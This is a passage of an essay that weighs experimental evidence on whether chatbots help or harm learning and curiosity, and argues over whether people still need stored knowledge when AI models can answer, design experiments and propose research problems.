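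The people who had practised with AI put in less effort, with about a quarter as many keystrokes, but wrote better letters. They outscored those who had practised alone by 0.38 standard deviations, and by 0.41 a day later. Despite their extra effort, those who had practised alone did not do measurably better the next day than those who hadn't practised. Of 150 outsiders who saw the study's design in advance, 65 per cent expected practising alone to work better than practising with AI.

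In another experiment, with 2,997 people, practice with the AI tool beat searching Google for examples and tips by 0.46 standard deviations. It also beat personal feedback from professional editors, who averaged 25 years' experience, by 0.20. In a final experiment, people who only looked at a letter the AI had revised improved as much as people who practised with the tool. Those who only looked seem to have learned from a good example.

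The scoring somewhat favours the tool, because the researchers marked letters on the same five principles it applied. When other readers chose which applicant to interview, the tool's advantage over practising alone was smaller (54 per cent against 50), and it had no advantage over the editors' feedback. A cover letter is also short and formulaic, so a single good example helps a lot, but writing an essay about the causes of the Civil War probably takes more than one example.

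Gregory Kestin's trial at Harvard also favours AI. It compared an AI tutor with an active-learning physics class, in which students work on problems together and the lecturer gives feedback. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, a later study of physics teaching, reports that students with the tutor in Kestin's trial learned more in less time and said they felt more engaged and motivated. According to the public broadcaster KQED, both groups worked on the same activities, and the tutor encouraged students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. Since both groups had to work, the trial shows that a chatbot can teach well, but it doesn't test what happens when the answers are easy to get.

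*The calculator analogy*, a paper on how people should use language models, cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that generally link using these models with higher achievement. But an average over many tools and lessons can't settle Leslie's question, which depends on what the tools did for the students.

### Which part of the work the machine does

The results conflict less when we consider which mental work people handed over. In the fractions experiments, the final test measured problem-solving, so people who took the solutions gave up practice in the skill being tested. In the cover-letter experiment, people handed over the drafting, but they had just learned the five principles and could compare the two versions to see how to apply them. Kestin's students solved the problems themselves with the tutor's help. A chatbot seems to harm learning when it replaces the work that teaches the skill,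 and to help when it supports that work or supplies a good example to study.

People's choices in the experiments broadly fit this account. In the second fractions experiment, 61 per cent of those with a chatbot used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, close to the control group's 77. But people who never used the chatbot solved 89 per cent. The chatbot can't have taught them anything, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with, in ways the earlier test had missed. The same may be true of those who asked for hints.

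Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their programmers and found a similar pattern in much smaller groups. Four people who had the assistant write all their code averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and averaged 86 per cent. Two people are too few to prove much, but if the pattern held in a larger group, it would count against Leslie's claim about speed, because these two got the answer first and asked questions afterwards.

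Asking a question can be part of the work. Some programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study spent several minutes on a single question, rereading the instructions and rewriting what they had typed. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from newer tools that write programs without waiting for questions.

Lehmann and colleagues came closest to testing friction itself, partly by accident. In a German laboratory, they gave students, almost all of them beginners, a 45-minute introduction to Python, with or without ChatGPT, and then tested them without it. In the first experiment, with 107 students, the computers unexpectedly blocked copying and pasting, so students had to type each exercise into the chatbot and retype its reply. Three weeks later, a second experiment with 69 students allowed pasting.

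Students who could paste asked for about three more solutions each than those who couldn't, but for no more explanations. They completed 1.7 more exercises and got about the same test scores. When the researchers compared students who had completed the same number of exercises, those who could paste got 1.4 fewer test questions right. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that easier access let students cover more topics but understand each one less well. They may be right, but their method almost guarantees such a result. It counts an exercise the chatbot solved as completed, so students who used the chatbot this way would score lower for a given number of exercises even if they had learned just as much from the others.

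On the same measure, each request for a solution was associated with 0.31 fewer correct answers, and each request for an explanation with 0.25 more. Without the adjustment for exercises completed, the link with explanations disappeared, and each request for a solution was associated with 0.2 fewer correct answers, which could be due to chance. This suggests that asking for explanations is safer than asking for solutions, but not that explanations improve learning overall. Access to the chatbot did not significantly change how much students learned in either experiment.

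Lehmann and colleagues also studied 113 students on two Dutch programming courses, using ChatGPT's outages to separate the effect of the tool from differences between students. They estimated that handing in one solution identical to ChatGPT's lowered a student's later grades by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten such solutions would then lower a student's grades by 0.6, which is hard to believe in courses where the average grade was 0.95, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

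Even if explanations are better, people often choose solutions. In the German experiments, participants asked for a solution in over half of their messages and for an explanation in about a quarter. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a chess training study in which students could get AI help whenever they wanted. They knew that overusing it would hurt their learning, but in difficult positions they asked for it anyway, and their performance still lagged in tests weeks after training ended.

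In the German experiments, the chatbot's effect also depended on what students already knew. It helped students who had scored above the median on the first test more than those below it, and the weaker students understood less with it than without it. This resembles Leslie's curiosity divide, though it concerns knowledge of Python rather than curiosity. In a far larger sample, however, Lira and colleagues found that the benefits of AI practice did not depend on how well people wrote at the start.

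### The missing evidence on curiosity

Liu and colleagues measured motivation by letting participants skip any problem without losing money. Once they no longer had the chatbot, people who had used it skipped more problems than the control group. The skip rates were 20 per cent against 11 in the first fractions experiment, and 8 against 1 in the reading experiment. In the better-designed fractions experiment they were 10 against 7, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that once people are used to getting answers in seconds, working alone feels like more effort. Leslie similarly fears that people will lose the habit of inquiry. But someone who gives up on a problem like (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10) in a paid online task may be as curious as ever about things they care about.

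One of Melumad and Yun's experiments is more relevant to curiosity. Their chatbot offered live web links alongside its summary, but people who received the summary weren't motivated to dig into the sources. Loewenstein's theory would explain this if the summary had closed the information gap. A simpler explanation is that they only had to write some advice and already had enough material.

A chatbot might also weaken curiosity by making people think they know more than they do, since they can't be curious about a gap in their knowledge they don't notice. The evidence is mixed. Lehmann and colleagues found that, among students who had improved equally, those with a chatbot rated their learning about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than those without one. Lira and colleagues found no such overestimate, and Melumad and Yun's chatbot users felt they had learned less.

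Other findings suggest that chatbots encourage curiosity. The later physics paper that summarises Kestin's trial cites a study in which AI-generated explanations raised sixth-grade pupils' interest during the lesson. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) consider earlier findings consistent with a link between chatbot use and wider exploration. But the link may exist because curious people are more likely to use chatbots, and interest raised during a lesson may not last after it ends.

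*What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) studied whether chatbots could provoke curiosity on purpose. Participants compared a direct answer with replies that asked a follow-up question, including one designed to arouse curiosity, and said which would make them more curious or more likely to continue. The study measured how participants expected to respond, but not whether they went on to ask more.

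These experiments didn't test Leslie's central claim about curiosity. None of them randomly assigned people to get instant or delayed answers and then counted their later questions about the subject, so they don't show whether a quick answer stops people from wondering further. They also didn't measure whether years of quick answers make people ask less.

Researchers could test the immediate effect with the methods Kang and colleagues used in 2009. They could give people an answer either at once or after a delay, then measure how many tokens or seconds they would spend to learn more about the subject. Testing the effect over years would be much harder, because a control group would have to do without chatbots. In the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, which took about an hour, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

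## Does a person still need to know what a machine can tell them?

Even if chatbots make people learn less, that matters only if they needed the knowledge. Some thoughtful people believe such knowledge is often unnecessary, and their arguments are better than the slogans Leslie parodies in "Answer Machines".

### The case for letting skills go

In June 2026 the University of Chicago announced that it would give all its students and staff access to Claude. Critics feared that students would never learn to write or argue for themselves. In *No, AI won't deskill students*, the blogger carlolc replied that this fear misunderstands what a skill is, because people are deskilled only when they lose an ability that is still useful to them. Hardly anyone can now do long division on paper confidently, but carlolc thinks nobody has lost anything by it, because people had already stopped needing to.

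The essay then poses a dilemma about any task a student might give an AI. If the AI does it badly, the student still needs the skill, and teachers who mark down bad work will push the student to learn it. If the AI does it reliably well, the student no longer needs the skill and can learn it for pleasure or not at all. In a messier case, the student needs the skill but finds out too late. carlolc blames this on universities that let fluent, empty work pass, as they did long before AI.

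The essay argues that people can judge work they couldn't have produced, since football coaches are often mediocre players and a good editor can say what is wrong with a novel without being able to write one. Writing proofs trains a student's judgement, but a teacher could also train it by having students judge a machine's proofs and correcting their mistakes.

The essay allows two exceptions. Teachers should protect some early stages of learning, when habits form most easily, and a few people, such as surgeons and pilots, should keep the skills they need when equipment fails. Everyone else can offload freely and learn "how to ask the right questions" instead.

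Leslie also wants people to ask the right questions, so the disagreement is about what that takes. Coaches and editors can judge work without producing it, but they know a great deal about football or fiction. A coach who had to look up the offside rule during a match would struggle to do the job. These examples therefore don't show that people can judge well without knowing the subject.

The dilemma also treats a machine as either reliable or unreliable at a whole task. An AI may write nine sound essays on the Civil War and a tenth with a serious mistake, and the reader has to recognise the tenth. And people sometimes need one skill to learn another. The exception for early stages allows for this, but if it covers reading, arithmetic and the outlines of history and science, it covers most of what schools teach children.

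### A notebook that counts as memory

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) give a more radical reason not to worry about what is in the head. In *The Extended Mind*, they argue that the mind can extend beyond the brain. According to the philosopher Brie Gertler, their argument has two parts. The first is that a device such as a calculator may be part of a person's thinking if they always carry it and consistently use it. The second, more contentious part is that a person's beliefs can lie outside the brain.

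Their example for the second part is Otto, who has mild Alzheimer's disease and writes down useful information in a notebook he always carries. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto hears about it too, finds the address in his notebook, and walks there. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook "plays for Otto the same role that memory plays for Inga" (quoted in the blog post *1998*, 2018).

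Clark and Chalmers don't think every source of information counts as part of a person's mind. In their example, Otto always has his notebook to hand, trusts what he reads in it, and wrote the entries himself after accepting them as true. They were less sure that the last condition is necessary, but it matters a lot here because most of what a chatbot can tell people is new to them. The argument therefore works better for someone's own notes than for everything a chatbot can say.

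Even Otto's notebook does less for him than Inga's memory does for her, because he opens it when he already has a question. Suppose he has written on one page that the museum closes on Tuesdays and on another that he is meeting a friend there next Tuesday. If Inga knew both facts, she might notice the clash while thinking about something else, but Otto will notice it only if he happens to read the two pages together. Many good questions come from noticing such clashes, like the one between Lincoln's promise and secession. An AI assistant that had read the whole notebook could warn Otto, but he would then rely on it to choose which clashes to mention. So even if Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's entries are beliefs, Leslie could still be right that people think better with facts in their heads.

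### Why looking things up takes knowledge

The American educationalist E. D. Hirsch argues in *‘You Can Always Look It Up’ ... Or Can You?* (2000) that people need knowledge even to use a reference book. He describes a 1987 study by the psychologists George Miller and Patricia Gildea of children who looked up words in a dictionary. One child wrote "Our family erodes a lot," meaning that they eat out. Another wrote that "Mrs. Morrow stimulated the soup". By the time the children had found a word and worked out its definition, they had usually forgotten the context that had made them look it up.

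Adults have a similar problem. Hirsch reports that an expert learns more new things from an encyclopedia than a beginner does, and learns them faster, even though the beginner has more to learn.

Hirsch attributes this to the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at one time. He says people can take in only three or four new items before they start losing some. His example is an entry that defines a planet as a non-luminous body revolving around the sun, adds that the term sometimes includes asteroids but excludes comets and meteoroids, and extends it to similar bodies around other stars. Someone who knows a little astronomy perhaps has to learn only how asteroids fit. A beginner has to keep track of asteroids, comets, meteoroids and the solar system, and may not know that the sun is a star. Stored knowledge doesn't enlarge working memory, but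 it lets a person treat several familiar things as one, like the words of the Beatles line in *Curious*.

Hirsch was writing about dictionaries and the early web, and chatbots remove some of these difficulties. He cites an estimate that readers need to know about 95 per cent of the words in a text to understand it. A chatbot can rewrite the text in easier words, explain what a star is, or tell a child that families don't erode. But ten simple answers still contain more than three or four new things, and a beginner has to remember the early answers to understand the later ones, which means learning some astronomy to follow the conversation.

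Hirsch also offers some evidence that facts make children curious, which the trivia experiments couldn't show. He founded the Core Knowledge Foundation, which promotes a curriculum rich in facts, and he says researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that pupils taught this curriculum used the library and looked things up more than other pupils. Teachers said that children who had run around museums pushing buttons became absorbed in the exhibits once they knew what vertebrates and invertebrates were. This is encouraging for Leslie, but Hirsch is promoting his own programme, and he gives no figures for library use and doesn't say how the researchers chose the comparison group. Schools that adopt such a curriculum may also have keener teachers.

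### From recalled facts to fluent skill

Hirsch explains why a beginner struggles to take in an answer. In *The Memory Paradox*, Oakley, Johnston and colleagues (2025) distinguish two memory systems to explain what practice does to the answer afterwards. Declarative memory holds facts that people recall consciously, which are quick to learn but slow to use. Procedural memory holds habits and routines, which take a lot of repetition to learn but then run fast and with little effort.

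A child learning that 4 × 3 = 12 has to recall it deliberately at first. With practice she knows it automatically, and she can then see almost at once that 12/3 is 4. A child who always uses a calculator gets the same 12, but has to work through each fraction step by step, which fills her working memory. Similarly, a physics student whose algebra is automatic can think about the physics. This is a good reply to carlolc's calculator argument, because a child who practises arithmetic gains more than the answers.

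Stored knowledge also helps people notice mistakes. Someone who knows their tables is surprised if a calculator shows 500 for 5 × 10, because they expected 50. Neuroscientists call the difference between the expected and actual result a prediction error, and it helps people learn as well as alerting them. Carl Hendrick, in *The Most Important Memory is Still the One Inside Your Head*, gives the example of a worksheet containing 8 × 7 = 102. A pupil who has always relied on a calculator may accept the figure because she doesn't know what answer to expect.

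Oakley and colleagues imagine a nurse who never learned her multiplication tables, enters a wrong number in a calculator, and gives a patient ten times the right dose. The example exposes a gap in carlolc's dilemma. The calculator worked perfectly and the nurse mistyped the number, so a more reliable calculator wouldn't have helped her. A chatbot might, because it could ask whether she meant such a large dose, but only when the mistake looks odd from the outside.

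Still, people can catch many errors with less knowledge than Oakley and colleagues suggest. Someone who has forgotten the five times table but knows that five tens is less than a hundred will notice that 500 is the wrong answer to five times ten. Someone who knows roughly when the American Civil War took place will notice if a chatbot puts Napoleon in it. This is a reason for schools to teach the outlines of many subjects, but not for everyone to memorise the details.

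The chapter's neuroscience also applies better to some kinds of knowledge than to others. Children use multiplication tables for years, so the answers become automatic, but hardly anyone practises the causes of a war enough to recall them automatically. For history, the chapter's more useful idea is the schema, an organised body of knowledge about what usually goes together, which a person can use to predict what to expect.

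Oakley and colleagues are least convincing when they link falling IQ scores in several rich countries to schools' retreat from memorisation. Too much else changed over the same decades, and their case for stored knowledge doesn't depend on the claim.

### Can questioning be taught on its own?

Leslie's case for facts would be much weaker if schools could teach children to ask good questions about anything. Rupert Wegerif, who edits the journal *Thinking Skills and Creativity*, says the evidence shows fairly conclusively that teachers can teach general thinking skills. He was replying to *Seven Myths about Education*, a 2014 book in which the teacher Daisy Christodoulou argued that they can't.

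Wegerif relies mainly on a large 2008 meta-analysis of critical thinking studies. The effect size was 0.38 when teachers taught critical thinking in separate lessons, 0.54 when they taught it as part of a subject, and 0.94 when they did both.

The first figure would have been close to zero if nobody could teach thinking apart from a subject, so a strict version of Leslie's claim looks wrong. But pupils did best when they also practised on a subject, as he would expect. The studies were also about critical thinking in general, and a pupil may get better at finding flaws in arguments without asking more interesting questions.

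Wegerif also cites a 2015 trial of Philosophy for Children, a programme of classroom discussion. The trial, carried out for a charity, found gains in maths and English. A larger trial for the same charity, published in 2021, found no gain in reading.

Wegerif observes that curious people tend to ask questions in almost any context, and he says teachers can encourage this by responding well when children ask. That seems plausible, but it concerns people's willingness to ask questions, not the quality of the questions. An inquisitive person who has never played chess may ask a dozen questions about a position, none of which would interest a grandmaster. Wegerif accepts that really good players have to remember a lot of games.

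Part of the disagreement is about the word "skill". The psychologist Daniel Willingham, on whom Christodoulou relies, denies that people can acquire a set of critical thinking skills and use them regardless of context. But he accepts that they can learn strategies that make critical thinking more likely. Wegerif would call those strategies skills, and mentions seeking evidence for claims as one of them. Anyone can learn to ask a chatbot for its evidence, but they need to know something about the subject to judge the evidence it gives.

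### Machines that choose experiments

In 2023 Leslie wrote that chatbots don't ask us questions because they only have answers. But AI models now design experiments, which involves asking questions nobody has answered yet.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models do this on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second AI wrote the code in every run. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, with up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model was twice as efficient.

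Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Leslie's contrast between people who ask and machines that answer is therefore out of date. To do well on these problems, a model has to work out which experiment would tell it most about what to try next, which is a demanding kind of questioning. But Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models the problem and a way of scoring the results. They count picking problems worth solving as part of good research judgement, but they didn't measure it. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, though with so few problems the drop could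 be due to chance.

The experts were also better at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Another model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so these results don't show that people still have the original ideas. Most of the experts' submissions, like most of the better AI ones, combined methods that other researchers had already published.

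Evidence on how well models choose problems is harder to find. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models read the research in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and propose new projects. The team then compared the proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models' ideas matched those in the papers only 18 per cent as well as the papers' ideas matched one another.

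The gap was much smaller for the problems the models chose than for the methods they proposed, which doesn't fit the comforting idea that people will choose the problems and leave the methods to machines. Experts who didn't know which texts were AI-written gave the lowest ratings to proposals that nobody else had made, though such a proposal could still be brilliant. Several of the models were small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the best models may do better.

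### If machines ask good questions too

If machines soon came to choose problems as well as Opus 5.5 chooses experiments, good questions, like answers, would become easy to get, and Leslie's economic reason for learning facts would be much weaker.

People might still be needed to judge what the machines propose. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, while humans agreed with each other an estimated 77 per cent of the time. With only 92 pairs of proposals, 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing. But models are improving quickly, and once their judgement improves, the need to judge their proposals will no longer be a reason for people to learn.

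Deciding what matters is different, because people who let an AI choose their aims give up something much more important than a chore. Somebody chose the eight problems in TasteVal and decided what would count as a good result. An AI could give excellent advice about such choices, but people who want to make them for themselves have to understand the options. A patient weighing a longer life against worse side effects can get the facts from a chatbot, but has to understand them before choosing. That takes enough background to follow the facts, but it doesn't obviously take years of stored knowledge.

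Another reason for knowing things applies even when a machine can solve the problem. In September 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a statement by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself. They accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, but say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. In the past, mathematicians who solved a famous problem usually had to find new ideas, which others then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a rush of machine-made results will disrupt this process. They also say that years of training have traditionally taught people to formulate new questions as well as produce answers, which is close to Leslie's view.

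Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he says that what counts as understanding changes over time, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and compares famous problems to the old struggle to measure longitude, a struggle nobody misses now that satellites do the work. In the other reply, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, also agrees that the value lies in understanding, but finds it strange to blame machines for producing results efficiently when universities have judged mathematicians by their lists of papers for decades.

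Doğan's complaint is fair and resembles carlolc's about marking. Nguyen's comparison with longitude is less persuasive. A navigator wanted to know where the ship was, and a satellite receiver provides that. But a mathematician who wants to know why a theorem is true doesn't learn that from a machine's assurance that it is true. The machine may be able to explain the proof very well, but the mathematician still has to follow the explanation, because people can't offload understanding to a machine.

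Some things may be worth understanding for their own sake. Even carlolc accepts that people value skills for independence, for pleasure and for their ties to a craft, though the essay sets those reasons aside because it is about skills that people need. Leslie makes little use of this reason either, since he says that facts are not ends in themselves. He is right about isolated facts, and knowing only the dates on which Virginia's convention voted does little for anyone. But someone may find it worthwhile to understand why Virginia changed its mind, even if they never have a practical use for the answer, and they can't understand it without keeping a few of the facts in mind. Still, a school can't use this reason to decide whether to teach the Civil War or musical counterpoint, or what to say to a pupil who finds both dull.
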